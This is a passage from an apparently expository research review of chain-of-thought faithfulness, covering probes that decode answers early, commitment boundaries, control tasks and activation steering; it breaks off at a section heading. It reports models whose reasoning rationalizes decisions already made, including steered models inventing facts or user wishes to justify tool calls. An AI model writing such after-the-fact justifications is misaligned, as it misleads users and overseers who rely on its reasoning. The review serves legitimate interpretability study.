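Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". If a model did this just as often after its answer was settled, a reader couldn't use these phrases to judge whether the answer was still open. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark every point where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization while answering MMLU questions. They then separated out the 215 of 522 chains of thought in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

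These confident chains had 0.020 such points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Expressions of doubt are therefore about twice as common when the answer is less settled, which makes them weak evidence of real uncertainty. *Reasoning Theater* claims in its abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but the confident chains still contain about half as many per step as the others, which does not support that claim.

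The timing is even less clear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, as would be expected if the model were writing about a change that had already happened. The pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed considerably with the choice of window or threshold.

Scalena and colleagues found that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers of hesitation at the start of sentences, both before and after the answer had settled. A reader therefore cannot reliably tell from a single "wait" whether the answer is still open.

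### How often the answer changes

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* uses forced answering after every sentence to find the last point at which the answer changes:

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }.

If the answer never changes, *t*\* is −1. In the series C, C, B, C, D, D, D, which starts at *A*₀, the last change is from *A*₃ to *A*₄, so *t*\* is 3.

The brief move to B in this series is typical. In Qwen3-4B, the average chain of thought contained about two such flips on multiple-choice questions and more than three on questions with numeric answers. The researchers treated them as noise and accepted a new answer only after it had lasted several sentences. This smoothing makes the answers look more stable. On multiple-choice questions, it raised the share of chains with no change of answer from 58.6% to 67%.

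Over all the tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. But the average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Chains in which the answer never changed | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 0.61 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 0.41 |
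| Numeric answer | 23.5% | 1.64 |

More than a quarter of the queries were tool choices, which almost never changed. If more of the queries had been mathematics problems, the main figure would have been much higher than 32%. The result for tools is consistent with Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that a probe could predict tool calls well before the reasoning began.

The researchers also used three harder tests, including GPQA-Diamond and problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. Answers changed more often on these tests, but 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens still came after the answer last changed.

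### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues wanted to know whether an answer settles gradually or in one step. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence *p*ᵢ, the probability of the most likely first token of that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence most:

i* = arg max (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁).

Suppose confidence is 0.20 without reasoning, then 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.93 after each of four successive sentences. The third sentence is the boundary because it brings the largest rise, 0.68.

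The formula always returns a boundary, even for a chain in which confidence rises evenly, so a boundary alone is not evidence of a jump. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. Confidence was mostly near either its starting level or its final level. After the boundary, it stayed above the midpoint between those levels in every chain, which is good evidence that the forced answer usually settles in one jump.

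The position of the jump depended mainly on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the test. The tests covered competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

Before the boundary, the models often had high confidence in an answer other than their final one. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, GPT-OSS wrote an average of 688 tokens when this happened and 306 when it went straight to its final answer. It also tended to produce the same wrong intermediate answers across attempts at a problem, so these seem to come more from the problem than from random sampling.

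Scalena and colleagues obtained these results from a selected set of chains. They dropped every chain where the model was already right without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In almost all the remaining chains, reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one. They also dropped chains in which two different answers began with the same token, as 49 and 420 do if the tokenizer splits off the 4. This removed about 9% of chains overall but 57% of Gemma's on the AIME problems.

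### Changing the numbers before and after the boundary

If the later reasoning has no effect on the answer, mistakes in it should do little harm. Scalena and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS 20B on AIME problems by shifting randomly selected numbers in the reasoning by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole chain and altered only numbers after the boundary.

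| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but altering half the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text can affect it too. The answer was also easier to preserve in the later condition, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary, whereas in the other condition it had only the corrupted text.

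Another problem is that the altered numbers may include the answer itself. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) measures this effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose worked solutions end with a sentence like "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 points when that final sentence was removed. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Likewise, if the boundary sentence in an AIME solution is the first to state the result, altering its number could change the model's answer even if the calculation before it had little effect.

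### Answers that form late

On some tasks, the answer can't be read from the model's activations until the reasoning is almost over. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with a small extra network to predict the final answer from a single activation at any point in the reasoning. They applied it to twelve tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on those tasks.

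The clearest case is parity, where the model has to work out whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. One more appearance reverses the answer, so a model that counts along the sequence can't determine the answer until the last digit. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, it rose to 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in the specially trained model.

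In another task, the models had to determine whether a path connects two points in a network. The answer could be decoded only once the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop. Xu and colleagues conclude that models plan only a short way ahead.

They did find early signals on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but they describe these signals as a vague gist of the answer. In almost every task, the early probe was less accurate than the same model answering directly without reasoning. This gap could also reflect the probe's limits, since it reads one activation at a time and the model can use all of them when it answers. Those limits don't explain the parity result, because the models were close to guessing on parity when they answered directly, and the same probe worked well once the count was complete.

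The early signals were still useful for finding questions that need no reasoning. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning when the probe was confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the parity questions, and its average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

Garcia found late settling in ordinary arithmetic as well. He had two Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 GSM8K problems, stopped them after each step and asked for the answer. The early-commitment ratio compares the first step with the complete reasoning:

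early-commitment ratio = (problems right after step one) / (problems right after all steps).

The ratio was 0.035 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.041 for the 7-billion-parameter model, or about four of the roughly one hundred problems each model eventually solved.

| Accuracy after | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Step one | 2% | 2% |
| Step two | 14% | 8% |
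| Step three | 27% | 14% |
| All steps | 56% | 49% |

The ratio shows that these answers weren't available at the start, but it is weak evidence of when they settled. By step three, the smaller model already had about half its final accuracy. The final accuracies are also low for grade-school problems, which suggests that the models or the scoring could have worked better. Because the ratio counts only right answers, it would not detect a model that settled immediately on a wrong one.

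### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. MMLU questions mostly test recall, while parity and multi-step arithmetic usually require written intermediate results, as Kudo and colleagues' longer equations did. The form of the answer also matters, because an early guess among four letters will match the model's later choice a quarter of the time by chance, while an early guess at an unrestricted number will almost never match.

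Which chains a researcher includes can change the result just as much. Suppose the answer never changes in 67% of chains, as in Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice results, and settles on average halfway through the other 33%. The average settling point over all chains is 16.5% of the way through, but it is 50% if the researcher drops the chains with no change. Scalena and colleagues dropped most such chains, so their boundaries describe problems on which the model needed to reason, and would come earlier on a typical mix of questions.

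Scalena and colleagues had removed the questions a model can answer without reasoning, and these include most of the easy ones. This may also explain why they found that the model mattered more than task difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty.

Boppana and colleagues describe the change as a gradual rise on GPQA-Diamond, while the other group describes a sudden jump. Both can be right, because the gradual rise is an average over questions. If ten chains each jump from wrong to right at a different point, their average accuracy climbs steadily.

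An answer can be unavailable at the start of the reasoning and still settle long before the end. On the numeric problems in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Qwen3-4B changed its answer at least once in 76.5% of chains, so the reasoning usually made a difference. But about half of the reasoning tokens came after the last change.

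## What a decoder can be reading instead of a decision

A decoder may be able to predict a model's answer before the model has decided on it, because the question alone can determine the answer. Suppose an exam asks a student to multiply 4,817 by 6,392. Someone looking over her shoulder with a calculator can predict that she will write 30,790,264 several minutes before she does, provided she makes no mistakes. The prediction comes entirely from the question, and the student doesn't know the answer yet.

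Parts of the answer take much less work to find than the whole. The product must end in 4 because 7 × 2 = 14, and it must be roughly 30 million because 5,000 × 6,000 = 30 million. A crude decoder could therefore get the last digit right every time and the first digit often, even though nobody has multiplied the two numbers. A model's activations at the end of a prompt contain information about the question, so a probe may succeed in the same way.

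### Why an unlimited decoder always succeeds

At temperature zero, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Let *x* be the prompt, *h* = f(*x*) the activation that a researcher records, and *a* = M(*x*) the answer. If no two prompts produce exactly the same activation, a decoder could work back from the activation to the prompt and then run the model itself:

a = M(f⁻¹(h)).

With no limit on what it can compute, such a decoder is right every time.

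Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues prove a similar result for BERT, an early language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, as long as different sentences produce different activations. The proof ignores rounding in real computers. The same reasoning would apply to a model with random weights, so an unlimited decoder's success isn't evidence about what a trained model has worked out.

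The decoder doesn't need to be much more powerful than the model to predict its choice. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) says that one person could in principle predict another with only slightly more computing power than the other has. He compares this to the computer science result that a program taking n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program taking n² steps. A probe's success is informative only because the probe is far weaker than the model.

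### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a measure of information that depends on the decoder's computing power. Its example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages are useless to a reader who can't break the code, but in the standard theory they contain full information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them.

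The measure starts with a set *V* of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes. Each decoder *f* turns an input *x* into probabilities for the possible answers *y*. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average penalty that any decoder in *V* can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

The usable information is the amount by which the input reduces that uncertainty:

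I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty without the input. If yes and no are equally common, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives one answer a probability of 90%, and that answer is right nine times in ten, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the activation supplies 0.53 usable bits.

In standard information theory, processing a message can never add information about anything else. It can make the information more usable, as decrypting a message makes its contents readable. Each layer of a language model can likewise put the answer into a form that a simple probe can read. In Kudo and colleagues' problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, probes applied before the reasoning found B almost every time but A only about half the time. The prompt determines both values, so that alone does not explain the probes' success on B.

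Even a very simple probe can do some work of its own, however. Suppose an activation contains two digits, *a* and *b*, each as a separate number, and a probe gives every possible sum *s* the score

2s(a + b) − s².

For 2 and 3, the scores of 4, 5 and 6 are 24, 25 and 24, so the probe picks 5. The formula always picks the right sum, but for each *s* it is only a weighted sum of *a* and *b* plus a constant, which a linear probe can compute. The probe can therefore succeed even if the model has stored the two digits without adding them, so its success on one-step addition is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has computed the sum, unless a further test shows that the model uses the sum.

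### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose measuring how much a probe can learn on its own. Their probes identified the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them by memorizing which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

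selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

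Pimentel and colleagues reject this approach. They argue that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and the activations containing the information, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. This is right if the aim is to measure how much information is present, but it doesn't help detect decisions, because the information about the answer was already in the prompt. They acknowledge that a model may make information easier to extract, and they call for a better definition of ease of extraction, mentioning the theory of usable information as a possible source.

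Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on random labels, less than 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. It would have ranked worst of the methods tested by selectivity (the gap between the two scores), but it ranked best in the paper's other experiments. A high control score may mean only that the model's activations make it easy to identify each word.

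The method also doesn't transfer directly to answers. Words recur in the training and test sets, so a probe can do well by memorizing their labels, but each question normally appears only once. If researchers assign random answers to questions, even a powerful probe can't predict the answers to new ones. Boppana and colleagues' random-label test therefore rules out errors in the procedure, but not the possibility that the probe works out the answer itself. A more demanding control would train the probe to predict something that follows from the prompt but that the model has no reason to compute, such as the product of two numbers that the model is only told to copy.

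Other controls test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of thought would recover the answer. Transplants from early positions worked more often, so a probe might have detected only an activation's position in the chain. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

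### Questions and trials

A pre-reasoning probe and a brain decoder predict different things. The activations at the end of a prompt are the same on every run, so the probe's output is too. The probe can distinguish questions that tend to get a yes from questions that tend to get a no, but it can't predict which runs of the same question will end in yes.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and says yes in 70 of the runs. The probe gives all 100 runs the same score, so it can't separate the yes runs from the no runs, and its AUC within this question is exactly 0.5. Someone who also had the random numbers the program was going to draw could predict each run, but those numbers are not in the activations.

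If we add a second question that gets 30 yeses in 100 runs, a perfect probe scores the first question higher. Of the 10,000 pairs of a yes run and a no run, it ranks 4,900 correctly and 900 incorrectly, and 4,200 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000 = 0.70, and no pre-reasoning probe could do better.

The same limit applies to any set of questions. Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and let p(x) be the probability of a yes for question *x*. The total variance of the answers then splits into two parts:

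Var(a) = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))].

In the example, Var[p(x)], the variation between questions, is 0.04, and E[p(x)(1 − p(x))], the average variation between runs of the same question, is 0.21. A pre-reasoning probe can account for only the 0.04, or 16% of the total.

In the button experiments, every trial has the same instruction and the same two buttons, so a decoder can't predict the choice by recognizing the situation. It has to use brain activity that differs from one trial to the next, though that activity may reflect only a habit of switching buttons. The equivalent experiment on a model would be to run one prompt many times and predict each run's answer from the activations before the first token. This would fail because those activations are the same in every run.

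The human equivalent of the experiment by Cox and colleagues would be to ask one person 1,000 yes-or-no questions and record their brain activity after each question but before they explain their answer. Few people would be surprised if a decoder worked well on those recordings, since the person has read the question and may already know the answer. The gap between an AUC of 0.99 for models and 60% accuracy for brains is therefore weak evidence about which of the two decides earlier.

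Researchers could look for a signal that varies between runs by recording activations after the model has sampled a few tokens. By then, two runs of the same prompt contain different text and therefore different activations. A probe trained on activations from 100 runs of one question, recorded 20 tokens into the reasoning, could in principle predict which runs will end in yes. It would have to predict the answer better than a reader who sees only those 20 tokens, because the words themselves might reveal which answer is coming.

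### Features of the question

Pre-reasoning probes compare different questions, so anything that differs between yes questions and no questions can help them. These differences include the concepts that Cox and colleagues think their probes detect, such as implausibility. Even more superficial differences can help. If most sentences containing "iPhone" in a test set are anachronisms, a probe that detects only that word will do well.

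Pimentel and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much a model adds to such simple clues. They calculate the gain, which is the information that the model's activations give about a label minus the information that a simpler representation *c* gives:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

Here *T* is the label and *R* is the activation. Compared with fastText, which represents each word the same way in every sentence, BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. They gave more information about grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, in all eleven, but by at most about 12%. So most of what a probe could find in BERT was available from the words alone.

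Comparing a probe with a classifier that only counts the words in a question works well for early answer decoding. If the classifier predicts the model's answer with an AUC of 0.95, a probe's AUC of 0.96 is little evidence about the model's computation. If the classifier reaches only 0.55, the probe has found something that required processing the sentence, though that might still be comprehension rather than a choice.

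### The correct answer and the model's answer

If a model is usually right, a probe that detects the correct answer will usually predict the model's answer too. This is different from detecting the model's decision, because a model can contain information about the correct answer and still give a wrong one.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found such a case in counting. They asked models to count the items in strings of identical items. The models answered exactly up to a certain length, typically about 50 items, and then failed abruptly. In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan trained linear readouts of the count on lengths the models could handle and applied them to longer strings. At the earliest layer tested, the readout kept rising with the true count in all six models, though more slowly than before. At the last layer, it fell as the true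 count rose. The early layers therefore still held some information about the correct answer when the model was going to answer wrongly, although none of the readouts gave the exact count for these longer strings.

The models' mistakes can show whether a probe detects the correct answer or the model's own judgement. On Anachronisms, the smallest Qwen model that Cox and colleagues tested was right 67.2% of the time with reasoning, while the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer, even perfectly, would have had an AUC of about 0.67 if the errors were evenly spread between yes and no, and at most 0.84 if they weren't. Unless many of the errors were responses that the scoring program couldn't read, the probe must have detected the model's own judgement, even when it was wrong.

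Han and colleagues tested this directly with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using a probe that read the reasoning so far. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, where chance would be 25% for each. The probe was clearly predicting the model's answer, not the correct one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

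### The candidate the model is about to name

In the middle of a chain of thought, a probe may also detect the candidate answer that the model is about to mention. Suppose a model writes, "Birch fits the first rule but breaks the second, so it must be Oak." Just before "Birch", the activation has to help produce that word, so a probe that returns "Birch" there has detected the model's next word rather than its conclusion. Just before "Oak", the next word and the final answer are the same, so a successful probe could be detecting either.

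Han and colleagues separated the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer by testing moments when the two differ. They built a set of synthetic puzzles, DecisionDepth, in which every candidate appears once in the question and in the same role, so that nothing superficial identifies the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. They found the first place where the model named a wrong candidate before it had named the right one, and recorded the activation one token earlier. They then trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another of the same design to predict the final answer. Both probes compared the activation with a vector for each candidate and picked the best match.

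| Model and task | Positions | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

In Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the next candidate was almost always readable, but the final answer was hardly readable at all. To compare the two scores fairly, Han and colleagues subtracted the chance level from each. The difference was then 0.696 for Qwen and 0.575 for Llama. The logical deduction result is weaker evidence because there were too few suitable positions, so the researchers had to include some where the model had already named the answer.

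The next candidate may dominate at the last layer only because that layer exists to produce the next token, so the researchers repeated the test at earlier layers. At layer 16, the probe could predict neither the next candidate nor the final answer. From layer 20 onwards, it predicted the next candidate with at least 90.6% accuracy, while its accuracy on the final answer stayed close to chance.

The final answer became readable only shortly before the model wrote it. The probe's accuracy was 18.2%, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion. It was 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher who tested only the last position before the answer could easily mistake the high accuracy there for evidence of a decision.

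A decoder may be reading an answer the model is about to mention rather than one it has chosen. This is less of a problem for probes applied before the reasoning starts, because the first word of the reasoning usually doesn't name an answer. It matters most for studies that follow an answer through the chain of thought.

### Planted signals

The low score for the final answer might mean only that the probe was too weak to detect it. To check this, Han and colleagues added a known signal, the correct candidate's vector, to each activation at full strength, one tenth strength and about one thirtieth strength, and retrained the probe each time. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy on the final answer was then 97.5%, 31.7% and 24.9%, respectively, compared with 22.1% when they added nothing.

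The probe could therefore detect a signal much weaker than the full-strength planted one. Any natural signal of the same form was probably weaker than a thirtieth of the planted one in Qwen, and between a thirtieth and a tenth of it in Llama. But the model may represent its final answer differently from the planted vector, and the test does not cover that case. On the logical deduction task, the probe missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find the final answer there is less informative.

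The researchers also tried larger probes on activations from before the reasoning. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% with a very simple probe to 95.9% with one of 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on new puzzles stayed close to the 17.6% expected by chance, between 15.7% and 19.3%, so the larger probes had only memorized more of the training puzzles.

A similar test on MMLU questions also found no sign of the answer before the reasoning. The probe scored 26.6%, against 25% for chance, although it found a planted signal at one tenth strength 88.2% of the time. Boppana and colleagues did decode answers early on MMLU, but Han and colleagues don't treat the results as contradictory, because the two groups used different models, prompts, positions and probes.

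### The opposite result on MMLU

A probe can predict the model's final answer better than the option the model is about to mention. Han and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length about MMLU questions and used an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues'. They tested the probe at every position where the next option the model mentioned differed from its final answer. Across 467 questions, the probe beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 23.0 percentage points for the next option and by 62.8 points for the final answer.

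The probe could read the final answer before the reasoning mentioned any option, scoring 40.2 points above the baseline. Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have gained only 17.5 points, so the probe wasn't just repeating recent text. This is good evidence that the activations contained information about the model's eventual answer, but it doesn't show that the answer was fixed.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain of thought, while the next option keeps changing. A probe for the final answer can therefore use the same evidence at every position. Even the best single letter for each question would match the next option only 57.7% of the time.

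Qwen3.5-4B, the model with the clearest imminent-mention effect on DecisionDepth, showed the reverse pattern on MMLU in a later exploratory test, so the model alone can't explain the difference. The task, the positions, the probe and the use of extended reasoning also changed. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by using the MMLU method on DecisionDepth, but the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly. In Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 improved on their own training data. Simpler probes had read the same kind of information almost perfectly, so the failure doesn't mean that the information was missing.

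### Checks for a decoding claim

These experiments suggest several checks for claims to have decoded a model's answer early. Passing them would show that a probe detects the model's own leaning. To show that the answer is already fixed, researchers must also try to change it.

1. **Compare the probe with a simple predictor.** A classifier that has only the words of the question, or the reasoning so far, sets the score to beat. Aaronson makes the same demand of brain decoders. He once wrote a program that predicted which of two keys people would press next, using only their earlier presses, and it was right about 70% of the time.
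2. **Test wrong answers separately.** The probe should predict the model's answer on questions the model gets wrong. If there are too few of these, the researcher needs harder questions.
3. **Run each question many times.** A single run can't distinguish a model that always says yes from one that does so 70% of the time.
4. **Predict the next candidate too.** Inside a chain of thought, a second probe should try to predict the next candidate at the same positions, with its own chance level. The final answer should still be readable where the two differ.
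5. **Shuffle the labels and check for fixed orders.** In one of Han and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on shuffled labels still predicted the next option 42.6% of the time, when chance was supposed to be 33.3%. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some options were more likely to come next. The researchers did not count that test as support for their claim.
6. **Plant a signal before interpreting a failure.** A probe that can't find a signal the researcher has added can't show that a natural one is missing, and neither can a probe that has failed to train.
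7. **Choose the layer and the threshold in advance.** Cox and colleagues could have avoided the slight inflation in their scores by choosing the layer on a third set of questions.

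## Whether the early signal causes the choice

Someone standing on a station platform can predict a train's departure from several signs, but only one of them, the guard's whistle, causes it. The driver leaves on hearing the whistle. The brakes hiss when the driver releases them, which is a side effect of preparing to leave. Passengers break into a run because they know the timetable, which also causes the train to leave.

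Producing each sign artificially would tell these cases apart. A whistle blown two minutes early might send the train off, but a recording of hissing brakes would not. Watching more trains wouldn't help, because all the signs predict the departure.

An early signal in a model can be related to the choice in the same ways. An activation that represents implausibility may drive the answer. The activation may instead be a by-product, like the value that Kudo and colleagues' models computed but did not need. Or a word such as "iPhone" may affect both the activation and, by another route, the answer.

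The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes prediction from causation. A decoder estimates P(yes | *s*), the chance of a yes when the signal is observed to be *s*. P(yes | do(*s*)) is the chance of a yes when someone sets the signal to *s*. Suppose a yes follows 90% of high signals and 10% of low ones. If half the answers are yes whichever level a researcher sets, the signal predicts the answer without causing it.

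### Steering a model's activations

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. If *x*ₜ is the activation at token *t* in one layer, the model continues its computation with

x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw.

Here *w* is the direction of the push and α sets its strength. Cox and colleagues used the direction of their difference-of-means probe, so a positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no.

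In the earlier two-number example, *w* was (3, −2). The activation (1, 2) came before a no and scored −0.12. Adding *w* with α = 1 changes the activation to (4, 0), which scores 0.83.

Any large push may disrupt a model, so a flipped answer could just be a sign of damage. Cox and colleagues therefore compared *w* with a random vector *r* that was perpendicular to it and equally long:

r · w = 0 and |r| = |w|.

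In the example, (2, 3) is such a vector. Adding it moves the activation just as far, to (3, 5), but leaves x · w at −1, so the activation gets no closer to yes. If steering worked only by disrupting the model, both vectors should flip about the same number of answers.

In this formula, a push with α = 1 equals the gap between the average no and the average yes. Cox and colleagues tested values of α from 2 to 20, so even their weakest push was twice the gap that occurs naturally at the end of the prompt.

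### Flipped answers and faulty reasoning

Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and pushed the models towards the opposite answers. Pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than pushing along random perpendicular vectors in all 20 combinations of model and task, usually by a wide margin. The margin was largest in the two biggest models, mainly because random pushes flipped fewer of their answers.

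The perpendicular vectors still flipped a considerable share of answers, generally levelling off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. Strong pushes also made many responses unreadable, so most tests ended before α reached 20. The models had originally got some of the control questions wrong. Those answers were probably less stable, which would raise the control's flip rate and make it harder to show that the probe's direction had a larger effect.

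To see how the models arrived at their new, wrong answers, the researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, check whether the reasoning contained a false statement and whether the conclusion followed from what came before.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

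In one case of confabulation, a model had correctly classified a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible. Steering the model towards yes with α = 8 changed its answer to plausible and produced the false claim that Messi is a basketball player. In another case, weaker steering (α = 2) changed a model's answer about "telling on people" from inappropriate to appropriate, and its output equated the behaviour with whistleblowing.

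In one case of non-entailment, the question described limes as the cheapest fruit on a stall and asked whether "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. The steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest but then answered that the statement was implausible.

Cox and colleagues use these failures to argue against two other explanations of the flips. Confabulated reasoning is coherent and supports the new answer, so the model has not simply broken down. In cases of non-entailment, the answer changes although nothing in the text supports the new one, so steering cannot work only by changing the reasoning.

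The argument against a breakdown is weaker than the examples suggest. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, drawn to check the judge's consistency, 108 were hallucinations, with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 47 were confabulations and 40 were cases of non-entailment. The sample includes strong pushes, which produced more hallucinations. When the judge classified the same responses again, it changed its classification in 18.5% of cases.

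The argument from non-entailment is sound, but steering could still work through the reasoning in other cases. If *w* represents plausibility in general, as Cox and colleagues suspect, steering along it could make the model misread the sentence about Messi. The false claim about basketball would follow from that misreading, and the answer would follow from the claim.

### Steering decisions about tools

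Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the same method to a model's decision whether to call a tool. Their vector was the difference between the average for requests that led to a tool call and the average for requests that did not. Adding this vector should produce tool calls, and subtracting it should prevent them. They tested each operation on 100 requests that they had not used to compute the vector.

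| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented, weakest to strongest push | Calls produced, weakest to strongest push |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10% to 49% | 16% to 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, Berkeley | 6% to 26% | 11% to 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10% to 11% | 3% to 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, Berkeley | 9% to 58% | 29% to 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the detailed results at the strongest setting range from 11% to 79%. The strengths were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM on the Berkeley benchmark, where the activations were much larger and the strengths were 10, 20 and 30.

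As a control, they steered with a true-or-false direction taken from a set of logic problems. This flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark, which is good evidence that the effect depends on the steering direction. However, the control tests only one alternative direction, whereas Cox and colleagues drew a new random vector for every question.

The weakest push, α = 4, was four times the natural gap between the two averages, yet 84% to 94% of Qwen3-4B's decisions stayed the same. This suggests that the direction has limited control over the model's decisions, so the model must also rely on other information.

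Steering may also have mainly changed decisions that were already close. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the model's reasoning before any steering was longer on the requests where steering flipped its decision than on those where it didn't. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards tool calls on When2Call, for example, the averages were 420 and 158 tokens, but in one other combination the difference was tiny. Longer reasoning probably means that the request was harder for the model.

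Steering usually made the reasoning longer, whether or not the decision changed. When Qwen3-4B kept calling a tool on When2Call despite being steered against it, its average reasoning grew from 208 to 477 tokens. In the earlier request for a salon in Pleasanton, the steered model wrote almost three times as much as it did without steering. It considered whether the city's name needed a state after it, then asked the user for more details. When the user asked for "Baby Shark", the steered model concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

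Two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how the responses had changed. They gave the same classification in 58 of the cases where steering had produced a tool call from Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. In the other five, it had mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. The judges were told which response had been steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to find a rationalization.

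Steering Qwen3-4B was much less effective when the model answered without reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest steering then prevented 18% of tool calls and produced 29%, compared with 49% and 62% when the model reasoned first. If the reasoning only justified a decision that was already fixed, leaving it out should have made little difference. The reasoning may have amplified the effect of steering, but steering also acted on more tokens when the model wrote more, which alone could explain the difference.

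### Where the push acts

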